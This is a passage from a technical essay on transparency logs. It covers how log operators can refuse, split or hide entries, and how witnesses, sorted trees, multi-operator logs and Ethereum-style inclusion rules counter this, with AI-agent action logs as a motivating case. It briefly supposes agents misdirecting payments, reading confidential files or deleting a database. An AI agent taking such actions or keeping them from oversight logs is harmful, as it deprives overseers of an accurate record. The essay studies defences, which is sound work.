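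The operator can still see that the bank is the sender and refuse all of its submissions. A relay that mixes submissions from many banks would also hide the sender, provided it doesn't reveal to the operator who sent what.

A serious drawback of logging only hashes is that readers can't see what was recorded. A domain owner couldn't search the hashes for example.com, so a certificate log of this kind would be useless to monitors. The insurer would likewise see that the bank had recorded something, but not what. Somebody has to reveal the record later, and a bank that changes its mind can refuse. Micali's encrypted message partly solves this, because the post office can reveal the contents even if the sender won't.

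The operator also loses the ability to screen entries. Any string of the right length could be a hash, so a spammer's submissions look the same as a bank's. The operator can require a signature from an approved sender, but that reveals the sender. Micali acknowledges a related weakness in his protocol, where Alice can encrypt nonsense, though she then gets a receipt only for nonsense. In a log, the operator would also have to store that nonsense permanently.

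### Test submissions

A client can measure how often refusals happen instead of trying to prove a single one. Suppose an operator refuses 1% of a client's submissions, chosen at random. If someone sends 200 test submissions that the operator can't distinguish from that client's, the formula used earlier for browser audits gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of seeing at least one refusal. Reaching 95% takes 299 tests, or nearly 3,000 if the operator refuses only one submission in 1,000.

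Tests that the operator recognises contribute nothing, because it will accept them all:

| Share of the 200 tests that the operator recognises | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Half | 63% |
| Nine in ten | 18% |
| All | 0% |

Chrome's test certificates fall in the bottom row if an operator chooses to look, since they come from an identifiable root.

A single refusal doesn't show that the operator is targeting anyone. If an overloaded log refuses 0.5% of all submissions, 200 test submissions have a 63% chance of including at least one refusal even when the operator is honest. The tester needs a comparison group of submissions that look like they come from other clients. With 2,000 submissions in each group, the tester would expect about ten refusals in the comparison group, and about 30 in the client's group if the operator was refusing an extra 1%. If the operator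 treated both groups alike, a split at least that uneven against the client would occur by chance about once in 900 trials. The tester has to submit both groups at the same times of day, or a busy hour could produce the difference.

The calculation also assumes that the operator refuses records at random, which an operator with something to hide has no reason to do. The 1% it refuses may be the records that report a mistake. In that case, it will accept all 200 test records if they look like the client's routine payments. The client would learn more by submitting one convincing record of a misdirected payment.

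Convincing tests can be difficult to produce. Each test needs a new certificate, because under RFC 9162 an operator that receives the same submission again is to return the existing receipt. A CA can't invent a certificate for somebody else's domain, since the specification treats a CA's signature on a draft as a binding intention to issue the certificate, and an improper draft as equivalent to an improper certificate. To test whether an operator is refusing certificates for example.com, the CA therefore needs the cooperation of the domain's owner.

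Even a well-designed test convinces only the person who ran it. The tester has no signature from the operator, so others have to take the tester's word that the submissions were sent. Sending them through relays would help. Publishing a hash of the full test plan beforehand would also help, because the tester couldn't later report only the unfavourable results.

In the misdirected payment example, the company is particularly well placed to recognise a test. It hosts the agent, so it can check any record the bank submits against its own files and see if the payment was invented. The bank would have to test the log with real payments that had gone wrong, and it could arrange those only with the help of the client, which may also want them hidden.

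## What if an entry is in the log but some readers are not shown it?

An operator can add a record to the log on time and still keep it from a particular reader by showing that reader a different version of the log, leaving the record out of a search result, or no longer answering requests. Many readers also rely on intermediaries. For example, few domain owners download certificate logs themselves, and the monitoring services they use instead have missed large numbers of certificates.

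### How a split view works

Take the four-entry tree again, and suppose e3 is a false certificate for example.com. The victim's software, unlike today's browsers, asks for an inclusion proof. The operator sends it a tree head with root r and the hashes d and g, and the proof is valid. Monitors get a list with a harmless certificate, x, in place of e3:

```
shown to the victim    e1  e2  e3  e4    size 4, root r
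shown to monitors      e1  e2  x   e4    size 4, root s
```

A monitor downloads its four entries, hashes them and gets s, which matches the root the operator signed. Neither reader can find anything wrong with its own version.

If the victim and the monitor compare tree heads, they will find that the operator signed two different roots for a tree of four entries. Anyone with the log's public key can verify this, and an honest operator would never have signed both. The signatures prove that the operator misbehaved, but they don't implicate any CA that may have helped it, as Treitz and Künnemann found.

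The comparison takes longer if the operator leaves e3 out, so that monitors see a three-entry tree. Two tree heads of different sizes don't contradict each other, and the operator can ignore a request for a consistency proof. But the monitor can wait until its list has a fourth entry, hash the first four entries and compare the result with r. The hashes won't match, and the monitor can publish its entries and both tree heads as proof. The operator can't merge the two versions later without being detected, because every new tree head has to extend whichever version the reader already has.

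Engineers call this exchange of tree heads gossip. In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), Li, Lin and colleagues checked the results published by one monitor that exchanged tree heads with Google and SSLMate. They found no log that had shown different versions to different monitors. But Ayer's tally includes four logs with inconsistent tree heads, and configuration mistakes caused the inconsistencies in at least two of them.

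According to *Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017), gossip detects a split view only after the victim has accepted the false entry, and an attacker who controls the victim's network can block the gossip. One protocol proposed for certificate logs kept a fixed-size pool of items to exchange, so the attacker only had to keep blocking until the evidence dropped out of the pool. If the false entry is a software update, the update can switch gossip off.

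### How many witnesses should a reader demand?

Witnesses check that a log's tree heads are consistent before readers rely on them. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed that a diverse group of witnesses countersign an authority's statements, so that clients can check the signatures themselves. In a log, the operator sends each witness the new tree head and a proof that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed. An honest witness that has signed one tree head will not sign another that conflicts with it. If the targeted reader and the monitor both require that witness's signature, the operator can't show them conflicting trees.

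With several witnesses, protection against split views depends on how many signatures relying parties and monitors require. Suppose there are ten witnesses, and relying parties accept a tree head with three signatures. The operator can show one version of the log to three witnesses and another to the other seven. A monitor that accepts seven signatures or fewer could then see a different log from the relying parties, even if every witness is honest. The monitor needs eight signatures, because three and eight add up to more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed both tree heads.

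Ayer made this point in December 2025 about Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a post describing a server that hands out encryption keys and uses a log to keep its operator honest. In a discussion opened by noident, Ayer wrote that the post suggested readers could require only a minority of witnesses. The server's own policy avoids this problem.

A dishonest witness will sign both versions. If everyone demands k signatures from n witnesses, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members, and the operator needs that many dishonest witnesses to split the log. A higher threshold makes this harder, but the log then stalls if fewer witnesses are offline:

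| Signatures everyone demands | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring seven of ten witnesses seems sensible for a reader who suspects collusion, if ten independent witnesses are available. Existing policies are less strict. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the ready-made policies that now ship with Sigsum, a log system for signed checksums. One of its test policies requires two of three witnesses, for reliability, so a single dishonest witness could enable a split view.

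Sigsum's first production policy uses two logs and three witnesses. Three separate companies run the witnesses, but they share a parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges is a weakness. Anyone who can direct the parent might obtain all three signatures and so meet any threshold the reader sets.

Public witness networks are still at an early stage. In 2024, transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* described an effort to start a global network using a device called the ArmoredWitness. As of April 2026, the Google team that maintains the company's certificate logs ran development and staging witnesses, but transparency.dev listed the team's production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks also offered testing and staging witnesses. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of a decent chance of bugs, and nobody is paged if that witness fails.

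Google, IPng and Geomys run certificate logs as well as witnesses. That experience equips them to run witnesses, but a reader choosing ten witnesses for a certificate log would soon be relying on log operators to vouch for one another. The reader should count the organisations that run the witnesses, and check who owns them, instead of counting keys.

Other designs need fewer volunteers. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a log that submits its tree root to a separately operated log, where readers can compare it with the root they received. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn put commitments to software packages in Bitcoin's public ledger. They estimated that covering the Debian operating system would cost less than $17 a day.

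### What witnesses do not check

A witness confirms only that the log has added entries without changing earlier ones. If the company in the misdirected payment example refuses to log the bank's record, the log's next tree head still extends the last one. Every honest witness will countersign it, so requiring signatures from all ten witnesses doesn't help.

Witnesses also don't need to see the entries, so an operator can obtain countersignatures for a tree that contains e3 and then refuse to send e3 to monitors. The monitors will know from the tree's size that they are missing one entry, but they can't prove to anyone else that the operator withheld it.

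An operator can also hide an entry by serving an old tree head. In the same December 2025 discussion, Ayer noted that the keyserver's monitoring software didn't check how recent a tree head was. A dishonest operator could therefore give monitors last month's tree head, which is genuine and has all its countersignatures, while clients used newer entries. Monitors need to set a maximum age and treat any older tree head as a fault.

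### Ten records out of twenty

Many readers want only a few entries and ask the log to find them, so the log can leave some out of the results. Figuera calls this problem the retrieval gap. In Figuera's system, Sello, services publish signed records of the calls an agent makes to them, and the agent's owner searches for these records using a reference derived from the agent's authorization token. Suppose 20 records match but the log returns only 10. Each of those 10 has a valid signature and inclusion proof, and the owner has no sign that 10 more exist.

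The operator may have withheld the missing entries, but there are also innocent explanations. The owner may have asked the wrong log, or the search index, which is separate from the tree, may be incomplete. Figuera planned to use Rekor, the public log of software signatures, but Rekor doesn't index the field that contains Sello's reference. Rekor's second version has no search index, according to NVIDIA's signing documentation, so clients have to find entries by reading the log's files. Sigstore, the project behind Rekor, offers the second version in production but is keeping the first version as its default for the foreseeable future.

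The most reliable remedy is for the reader to download every entry, check the list against the signed root and search the copy, as monitors do. The operator never learns what the reader is looking for, so it doesn't know which entry to hide. Meller's *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors* (June 2026) presents CertObserver, a commercial monitor that performs this check.

For certificates, this takes a lot of data. Li and colleagues counted 50 active logs in October 2018, which held about 15 TB and were growing by 44 GB a day. By 2022 the logs were receiving around 15 million records a day, or roughly 85 GB at the average size measured in 2018. A log of agent actions could be much smaller, since a Sello record takes 467 bytes and a million of them a day would total less than half a gigabyte.

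Even a complete copy of the log helps only if somebody examines it. Hof and Carle describe an attack in which a software archive offers a victim a malicious version 1.2.1, then immediately offers everyone a clean version 1.3.0. Version 1.2.1 is in the log, but other users are unlikely to come across it, and the package's maintainer, who would notice it, may be involved in the attack. Hof and Carle suggest a minimum interval between releases, or an alert when two come close together.

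### A signed statement that nothing is missing

Figuera suggests another remedy, in which the log operator signs search results along with a statement that they include every match up to a given tree size. A reader can't verify the statement alone, but if it is false, it becomes evidence against the operator. Suppose the insurer receives ten payment records and a signed statement that there are no others. If the bank holds an inclusion proof for an eleventh, at a position within the stated tree size, the proof and the signed statement together prove that the operator lied.

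The insurer and the bank still have to find each other, or someone with a full copy of the log has to repeat the search. A signed statement therefore deters an operator that expects occasional checks, but does little to deter one that is confident nobody will check. It uses almost no bandwidth, and I would want it as a minimum wherever readers rely on searches.

### Proofs from a sorted tree

A sorted tree lets the reader verify the result without a second party. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, sort certificates by domain name spelled backwards, which puts all the names under one domain next to each other:

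```
position   name               sorted as
0          example.org        gro.elpmaxe
1          example.com        moc.elpmaxe
2          sub.example.com    moc.elpmaxe.bus
3          example.net        ten.elpmaxe
```

Suppose a reader wants every certificate for sub.example.com and the names below it. The answer consists of the certificate at position 2, its neighbours at positions 1 and 3, and the hash of the entry at position 0. The reader takes these steps:

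1. Check that the name at position 1 sorts before the requested range and the name at position 3 sorts after it.
2. Hash the three entries received.
3. Combine the hashes for positions 2 and 3, then those for positions 0 and 1.
4. Combine the two results and compare the final hash with the signed root.

If the hashes match, no other entry in the tree can fall within the range, because the three entries occupy consecutive positions. A proof of absence is even shorter. A certificate for shop.example.com would have to sit between the entries at positions 2 and 3, so those two entries and one hash covering positions 0 and 1 are enough to prove that there is no such certificate.

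A certificate log can add entries only at the end of its main tree, so it can't keep that tree sorted. Dahlberg and Pulls instead have the log build a small sorted tree for each batch of new entries and include its root in the signed tree head. A domain owner receives one proof per tree head and can detect missing proofs because the tree heads are numbered in sequence. Anyone can deliver the proofs, even a monitor the owner distrusts, because omitting a matching entry would make the proof invalid. They estimated the owner would receive about 24 Kb of proofs per log each day.

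The operator could still include a certificate in the main tree but omit it from the sorted one. Any monitor that downloads the batch would detect the omission, so the design needs at least one honest monitor and protection against split views. It also needs logs to support an extension to the tree head, and Dahlberg and Pulls knew of none that did.

Key transparency systems, which publish users' encryption keys, also organise their data for lookup by name. In the IETF's draft standard *Key Transparency* (2023), a client can ask for a user's latest key or a particular version, and the server returns it with an inclusion proof. The version matters because otherwise a server could return a genuine key that the user had already replaced.

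An agent log would naturally be sorted by the reference that owners use to search. But sorting can't help if a record carries the wrong reference, because the owner would receive a valid proof that no more records match while the missing one sat elsewhere in the tree.

### Certificate monitors miss certificates

Most domain owners leave downloading the logs to a monitoring service, so they have to trust its search results. Li and colleagues tested five of these services. In October 2018 they searched for the certificates of 1,000 of the most popular websites, and in January 2019 for those of 5,000 less popular ones. Nobody has a definitive list of a domain's certificates, so they combined the results from all five services and measured how much of the combined set each service had missed.

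The services each missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the certificates for the popular sites, and between 0.1% and 22.2% for the less popular ones. The combined list was probably incomplete as well, since adding the fifth service's results to those of the other four still produced 5,743 new certificates for the popular sites.

In a smaller test, the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew what the services should find. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours of its submission to the logs. Facebook's service was still missing 21 after about four weeks.

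Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, repeated the comparison every day for 52 days in early 2020, with six services and about 4,000 domains. They collected 964,050 different certificates. Searching daily allowed them to separate certificates that a service missed at least once from those it never returned:

| Service | Missing in 2018, popular sites | Missed at least once in 2020 | Never returned in 2020 |
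|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Entrust | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The last column matters most to an owner who searches regularly. Everything that crt.sh missed in 2020 appeared later, nearly all of it within six days. SSLMate's figure for 2020 comes mostly from two searches that failed with an error message. In 2018, SSLMate missed many certificates because it excluded four shared domains, such as amazonaws.com, to protect their customers' privacy.

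Search failures are worse when users get no warning. Entrust returned at most 5,000 certificates per search. This limit caused most of its omissions but affected only 22 domains. Facebook's service lost or duplicated certificates when results filled several pages. After Sun and colleagues reported this, Facebook limited results to 10,000, with the oldest first. A search for microsoft.com then returned only expired certificates.

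An attacker could exploit some of these faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have returned a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". The log would have been working correctly, and the attacker wouldn't have needed help from its operator or Entrust.

These measurements are more than six years old, and Sun and colleagues list Google's search service as suspended, so the percentages are a poor guide to choosing a monitor today. They are more useful as evidence of how easily a service can omit records without its users noticing.

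Sun and colleagues propose independent "watchers" that regularly compare the results of several monitors. Treitz and Künnemann note that monitors could check one another. Comparison works well for accidental faults, which tend to recur, but it may fail against deliberate omission because the watchers discard most certificates that only one or two services return, on the assumption that they are irrelevant. If four of six monitors hid the same certificate, a watcher could discard it even though the other two returned it. Li and colleagues suggest that CAs issue test certificates, though a dishonest monitor might recognise them.

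### Throttling and outages

An operator or monitor can also hide an entry temporarily by answering slowly or not at all. Free search services often limit requests. Censys allowed 250 free searches a month when Li and colleagues tested it, and Facebook adjusted its speed to the number of users. A reader who runs out of searches halfway through a list of domains has an incomplete result, even if every answer so far is correct.

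An operator could meet an availability target while selectively denying service. Sigstore aims for Rekor's public log to be available 99.5% of the time, which permits 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The target covers five named functions, which do not include searching the index. Blocking a single reader would also barely change the overall average, since that reader makes only a tiny share of the requests.

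A short outage may hide an entry for long enough. If the insurer sets its client's premium on 1 July, the company needs to hide the misdirected payment only until then. It could report a fault on 30 June, then restore the log two days later and show everyone the same complete tree, so neither witnesses nor sorted trees would reveal anything wrong.

The insurer could reduce the risk by reading an independent copy of the log, or by downloading the log every day through a connection the company doesn't associate with the insurer. It could also refuse to set the premium until it has a recent tree head and all the entries the tree head covers. The company would then gain nothing by hiding the record until the deadline, though an honest company with a broken server would have to wait for its quote.

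## Do several operators or forced inclusion take away the power to omit?

Adding operators helps a submitter who wants an entry logged, since one honest operator may be enough. It helps less when the submitter wants the entry hidden, because the submitter can choose which operators to deal with. Some designs also force an operator to include whatever another has accepted. Some operators of Ethereum, a blockchain, began excluding certain users in 2022, which provides evidence of how a large group of operators behaves under pressure to omit.

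### Eight logs and two thresholds

Suppose eight logs each have a different operator, and the insurer reads all of them. If seven operators refuse the bank's record of the misdirected payment, the insurer will still find it in the eighth log. If the insurer reads only three of the logs, at least one of those three operators has to be honest for the insurer to find the record.

Browsers require receipts from two logs, so one honest log is not enough to get a certificate accepted. An honest CA is blocked only if at least seven of the eight logs refuse its certificate. Colluders can hide a false certificate with just two dishonest logs, by collecting a receipt from each and never submitting the certificate to the other six. Both logs must be dishonest because an honest one would publish the certificate.

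Treitz and Künnemann use this to work out how many operators must be honest. If a browser requires n receipts from a pool of N operators, an attacker who knows which browser the victim uses can pick any n of them. At least N − (n − 1) operators must therefore be honest, or at least not colluding. The major browsers require two receipts and trust seven or eight operators, so all but one, or six or seven, must be honest. Some certificates valid for more than 180 days need a third receipt, but only two of the three have to come from different operators, so the number of honest operators needed stays the same.

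If browsers keep demanding two receipts, a ninth log gives honest submitters another place to go and colluders another possible accomplice. Demanding more receipts makes collusion harder. To illustrate, suppose each of eight operators has an independent 5% chance of being willing to collude:

| Receipts demanded | Dishonest logs needed to hide an entry | Chance that enough are willing | Refusing logs needed to block an entry |
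|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.7% | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | negligible | 1 |

The last column shows the drawback of requiring more receipts. Each extra receipt reduces the number of logs that must reject an entry to keep it out, and if a browser required all eight, any operator could veto any certificate. Accidental outages would also matter more. If each log were available 99% of the time and failures were independent, all eight would be up only 92% of the time.

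Assuming independence is optimistic in both cases, because operators in one country can receive the same court order, and one company can own several operators.

### No entry, no effect

Receipts matter because browsers reject certificates that lack them. Under this rule, which we can call "no entry, no effect", refusing to log a site's certificate amounts to a denial of service. If every log refuses, visitors get an error page and the owner soon hears about it. The owner still can't prove who refused, for the reasons given earlier, but can complain or look for another log without proof.

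The rule also works for software. In the system Fotiou and colleagues built, a program can't run without an inclusion proof, so a log operator who refuses to record a release also stops people from running it. They suggest that the receiving system could wait until the entry has been in the log for a set time. Monitors could then spot a malicious release before it runs, but urgent security fixes would also be delayed.

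Hof and Carle designed a similar check for the installer used by the Debian operating system. On average, an inclusion proof took 1.3 kB to request and 2.9 kB to receive. To save traffic, they suggest distributing proofs through the mirror servers that already carry the software. This would also make it harder for a log operator to withhold a proof from one chosen user. They also suggest submitting each release to several logs and having the installer accept it once enough of them confirm it, so that one broken log can't block an update.

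That precaution matters because the rule gives log operators more power. An operator that refuses to log a security fix can leave users running the vulnerable version, whereas without the rule they could install the fix. The rule is safest where somebody would quickly notice a missing release and the submitter can use other logs.

For AI agents, the rule can work where an action needs an outsider's cooperation and the outsider can check for an entry first. If an agent publishes software, its users' installers can check. Banks now make payments whether or not anyone has logged them, but a bank could refuse to pay until it received an inclusion proof for the instruction. The company in the misdirected payment example could then not have kept the payment out of its log, because the bank wouldn't have paid without the proof. Since the company runs the log, the bank should also require witnesses'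 signatures to guard against a split view.

Even then, the entry would record an instruction to pay a certain account and would look like any other payment, so the insurer would need other information to learn that the account was the wrong one. The bank would also have to wait 12 minutes for the entry to appear, which is acceptable when paying a supplier's invoice but too long for a customer at a shop counter.

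The rule can't cover actions that take effect without an outsider's approval. For example, an agent may read a confidential file, give a customer bad advice or delete a database on the company's own servers. Only the company's own software could require a log entry before these actions. An outsider may also have little reason to enforce the rule. A shop that rejects an agent's order because it has no proof loses the sale, and the agent can buy from a competitor. Browser makers were able to impose their rule because a few of them control how most people reach websites.

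### One log with several operators

Wanner and colleagues point out another drawback of separate logs. Nobody can find all of a domain's certificates by consulting one log, so domain owners depend on monitors that copy many logs. The group's protocol, Logres, instead lets several organisations run a single log together. It is Byzantine fault-tolerant, meaning it still works if a limited number of members crash, lie or conspire.

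Take five organisations, A to E, and suppose D and E are dishonest. The bank wants to log its record.

1. The bank sends the record to three members, one more than the number that may be dishonest. It happens to choose C, D and E. D and E discard the record, but C keeps it.
2. Each member signs the set of entries it has collected and sends the set to the others.
3. Over the next two rounds, members forward any new sets they receive and add their own signatures. If a member has signed two different sets, the honest members find out and treat its contribution as empty.
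4. Each honest member merges the sets, adds the new entries to the log and signs the result. Readers accept it once it has three signatures.

C's set contains the bank's record, so every honest member adds the record to the log. D and E can't remove it by leaving it out of their own sets.

D and E might try to make the honest members disagree. D could prepare a second set, hold it back until the last round of forwarding and show it only to A, which would have no time to warn B and C. The protocol prevents this by requiring more signatures in each round. In the third round a set needs three, and D and E can supply only two. The third would have to come from an honest member, which would already have forwarded the set to everyone.

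Logres tolerates f dishonest members out of n as long as n is greater than 2f. Readers can't tell which members are honest, so they require f + 1 signatures to be sure that at least one signer is honest. The honest members must be able to supply that many signatures by themselves, or the dishonest ones could stop the log by refusing to sign. A log with seven or eight members can therefore tolerate three dishonest ones, while today's browser rules tolerate only one colluding operator in a pool of that size.

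Browsers could get the same tolerance from seven separate logs by requiring four receipts, but a submitter would then need four operators to accept its entry. In Logres, a submitter needs only one honest member to accept, because the protocol obliges the others to include whatever that member proposes. An operator that wants to keep an entry out has to break the protocol, and a minority of operators can't exclude the entry even by doing so.

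This protection takes time and bandwidth. A full run needs f + 3 rounds of messages, or five in the example, and the submitter must send each entry to f + 1 members. Throughput falls as the group grows, because every member sends its entries to all the others. In tests on a simulated network, with two dishonest members allowed, the prototype could handle the load of one of the largest certificate logs of the time, about 93,000 certificates an hour, with up to 25 members. With five members and a 20-millisecond delay on each link, a single entry took 88 milliseconds to process. Certificate logs that allow themselves 24 hours to add a certificate could run the protocol with rounds lasting several hours.

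The guarantee depends on messages between honest members arriving on time. A member with a broken connection counts toward the number of faulty members the protocol can tolerate. The members also need protection against floods of junk. Wanner and colleagues leave this to whoever builds on the protocol, but suggest measures such as rate limits and checks on who is submitting. Those rules would again give members a reason to reject entries, so it matters who writes them. For a log of agent actions, five members that all depend on the same AI company for their income would offer little more protection than one.

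### Logs that record one another's tree heads

Organisations that don't want to run a log together can still check each other. In Hof and Carle's cross-logging design, log A submits its new tree heads to log B as ordinary entries, and B returns a receipt for each. A reader who looks up an entry in A also checks that B holds a tree head covering it. A monitor with a full copy of A finds A's tree heads among B's entries and recomputes each root from its copy. If a root doesn't match, A has shown somebody a different version of its log.

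B can't frame A, because A signs its own tree heads. If B drops one, A can show the receipt B issued for it. A also can't tell which readers check with B, so it risks exposure whenever it shows anyone a false version. The readers who check with B therefore give some protection to those who never do.

If A and B collude, the design offers no security. Adding more logs makes an attack harder, since one honest log is enough to detect a split view. Hof and Carle wanted outside operators because they thought an attacker who compromised one of a group's logs could probably compromise the others. B needs to support only one new type of entry, so a certificate log could in principle serve as B for a log of software or agent actions.

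Cross-logging also gives A's tree heads a date set by B. An operator that misses a deadline might sign a tree head late and backdate it. If a tree head dated Monday first reaches B on Wednesday, B's log records the delay.

Like witnessing, cross-logging doesn't help with refusals, because A's tree heads remain consistent without the refused entry.

### Selective exclusion on Ethereum

Ethereum is a ledger kept jointly by thousands of computers. Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks one participant at random to add the next batch of transactions, called a block. This participant, the proposer, controls only what goes into that block. Most proposers take ready-made blocks from specialist firms called builders, through intermediaries called relays.

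Pending transactions usually circulate in public before anyone includes them in a block, so outsiders can see which ones were waiting and which blocks left them out. Outsiders have no similar way to see which submissions a certificate log refused.

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides the link between the sender and recipient of a payment. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) found that Ethermine, a group that produced Ethereum blocks, included Tornado Cash transactions in about 203 blocks a day before the sanctions and about 21 afterwards, a fall of almost 90%. The other large producers' numbers fell by 50% to 65%, at least partly because fewer people were using the program.

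Ethereum switched to its present system of proposers that September. Over the next two months, the largest relay, run by a company called Flashbots, delivered 203,971 blocks, about 46% of the total. None contained a Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal, because the relay filtered them out. BloXroute ran a relay without such a filter, and 824 of its 23,009 blocks contained at least one. At that rate, about 7,300 of the Flashbots relay's blocks would have contained one.

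These numbers make the elaborate test for selective loss described earlier unnecessary. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) reports that several relays also announced that they were filtering. Their filters were imperfect. For example, OFAC listed new addresses on 8 November 2022, and Flashbots updated its relay's list two days later.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored* reports that filtering relays handled more than half of all blocks in the 24 hours before 14 October 2022. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) puts the share at 80% in November 2022 and 27% in May 2023. By then, more than 60% of validators, the participants who take turns as proposer, were using relays that didn't filter. These figures count all blocks from filtering relays, though most of those blocks would have contained no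 Tornado Cash transactions even without filtering.

### Why the excluded transactions still got through

Tornado Cash transactions still entered the ledger throughout this period. If a fraction c of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is an independent draw, the transaction waits for 1/(1 − c) blocks on average. That is five blocks, or one minute, when c is 80%, and about 16 seconds when c is 27%. Wahrstätter and colleagues measured an average delay of 15.8 seconds in August 2022 and 29.3 seconds in November. Filtering can't explain the whole increase, because other transactions also became slower after the switch to the new system.

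*Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (Boss and Bodó, 2025) likewise finds that partial enforcement didn't eliminate sanctioned transactions. A one-minute delay would hardly matter for a public record, but it could cause a bid placed just before an auction closes to miss the deadline.

Validators vote on one another's blocks, and those that kept Tornado Cash transactions out of their own blocks still voted for blocks that included them. If a majority had voted against such blocks, the transactions could no longer have entered the ledger, and their exclusion could have become permanent. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no blockchain of this type can guarantee inclusion once more than half of its validators are censoring.

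Money doesn't seem to explain why some proposers resisted censorship. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?*, by Jon Durfee and Michael Lee on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2025), studied the ten largest proposers up to December 2023. The top two, with about 40% of blocks between them, kept accepting blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions, although those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees. Durfee and Lee conclude that large participants who valued openness sustained it. From August 2023, however, nearly all the Tornado Cash blocks these two proposers accepted came from a single builder, so a transaction could have thousands of potential proposers and still depend heavily on one company.

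The sanctions had a much larger effect on how much people used Tornado Cash. Wahrstätter and colleagues counted 16,347 deposits and withdrawals in July 2022 and 1,630 in October. They think the main reason was that the program's website had gone offline, so users had to deal with the underlying code directly. A ledger that accepted every transaction would not have prevented this drop, because people were submitting fewer of them. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on 21 March 2025, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found no recovery in use by June.

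### Inclusion lists

Control over the contents of Ethereum's blocks is still concentrated. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) report in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* that two builders assembled more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, the average block left out 8.3 transactions whose fees qualified them for inclusion. Builders make extra money by choosing and ordering transactions, so many of these omissions may have been unrelated to sanctions.

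An inclusion list takes part of that choice away from the builder. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) outlines the best-known proposal, FOCIL, in which several validators watch the pending transactions during each 12-second slot and each publish a list. The builder must include the listed transactions, and the other validators do not vote for a block that omits any of them without a valid reason, such as a lack of space. One honest list-maker is enough to get a transaction in, much as one honest member is enough in Logres.

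Spiesberger and Hartenstein argue that bribery could defeat these lists cheaply. A list-maker who leaves out a transaction faces no penalty, so a small bribe makes the omission worthwhile. They calculate that keeping a typical transaction out of a block costs about €0.10 today, and that bribing a whole committee of list-makers would cost less than €2. Keeping a transaction out for an hour, or 300 blocks, would therefore cost about €30 now and less than €600 with lists.

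An alternative, FairFIL, requires each builder to publish a list of the transactions it has excluded, and a committee checks that the list is complete. The next builder must include every listed transaction or lose its entire reward for the block. A builder can therefore delay a transaction by one block, but extending the delay costs roughly ten times as much as under earlier proposals.

Both estimates assume that everyone takes any bribe that leaves them better off. The New York Fed's evidence suggests that some large proposers wouldn't, so the real costs could be higher. But a system that depends on their goodwill is vulnerable if they change their minds or sell their business.

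For a transparency log, FairFIL would require the operator to publish its refusals and another operator to then log the refused entries. The committee can check a builder's list because its members see nearly the same pending transactions. A log would need a similar public pool of submissions, because without one the operator could also leave a refused entry off its list of refusals.

Ethereum doesn't yet have inclusion lists. Spiesberger and Hartenstein expected FOCIL to arrive in late 2026, but Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reported on 4 December that developers had agreed to remove it from the planned Hegotá upgrade to focus on protection against quantum computers.

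### Forced inclusion

Rollups are services that process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it. A single operator, the sequencer, usually decides which transactions to process, so a rollup resembles an ordinary transparency log more than Ethereum does. Many rollups limit the sequencer's power through forced inclusion. If the sequencer ignores a user, the user can post a transaction to a queue on Ethereum, and the rollup's rules then require it to be included, usually within a fixed delay.

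The strength of this guarantee varies. *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (2025) summarises a December 2024 count by L2Beat, a site that tracks rollups. In 12.5% of rollups, users had no remedy if the sequencer failed or censored them. In another 10.4%, they could force a withdrawal through Ethereum. The remaining 77% or so used one of two designs. The first lets users get a transaction processed without the sequencer. The second stops the sequencer from skipping chosen transactions in the queue, but the sequencer can still stop processing altogether. Even so, the second design makes omission much more conspicuous, because the sequencer has to halt the service for everyone to keep one transaction out.

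A forced queue can also have a blacklist, which gives whoever controls it the power to omit new transactions. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes such a queue. Changes to the blacklist go through the queue too, so the rollup must first process the transactions already ahead of them. Once a change is in the queue, however, it blocks any new transaction that the blacklist covers.

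The company in the misdirected payment example could offer forced inclusion too. The bank would post its record to a queue run by someone else, and the company would have 24 hours to copy it into the log. After that, readers would reject any tree head that didn't cover the record, so the company couldn't leave it out without making the whole log useless to them. But it could still hold the record back for up to 24 hours. If the bank posted the record on the evening of 30 June and the insurer set its premium the next morning, the record might not be in the log yet, so the insurer would have to read the queue as well.

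## Can anyone detect agent actions that were never sent to the log?

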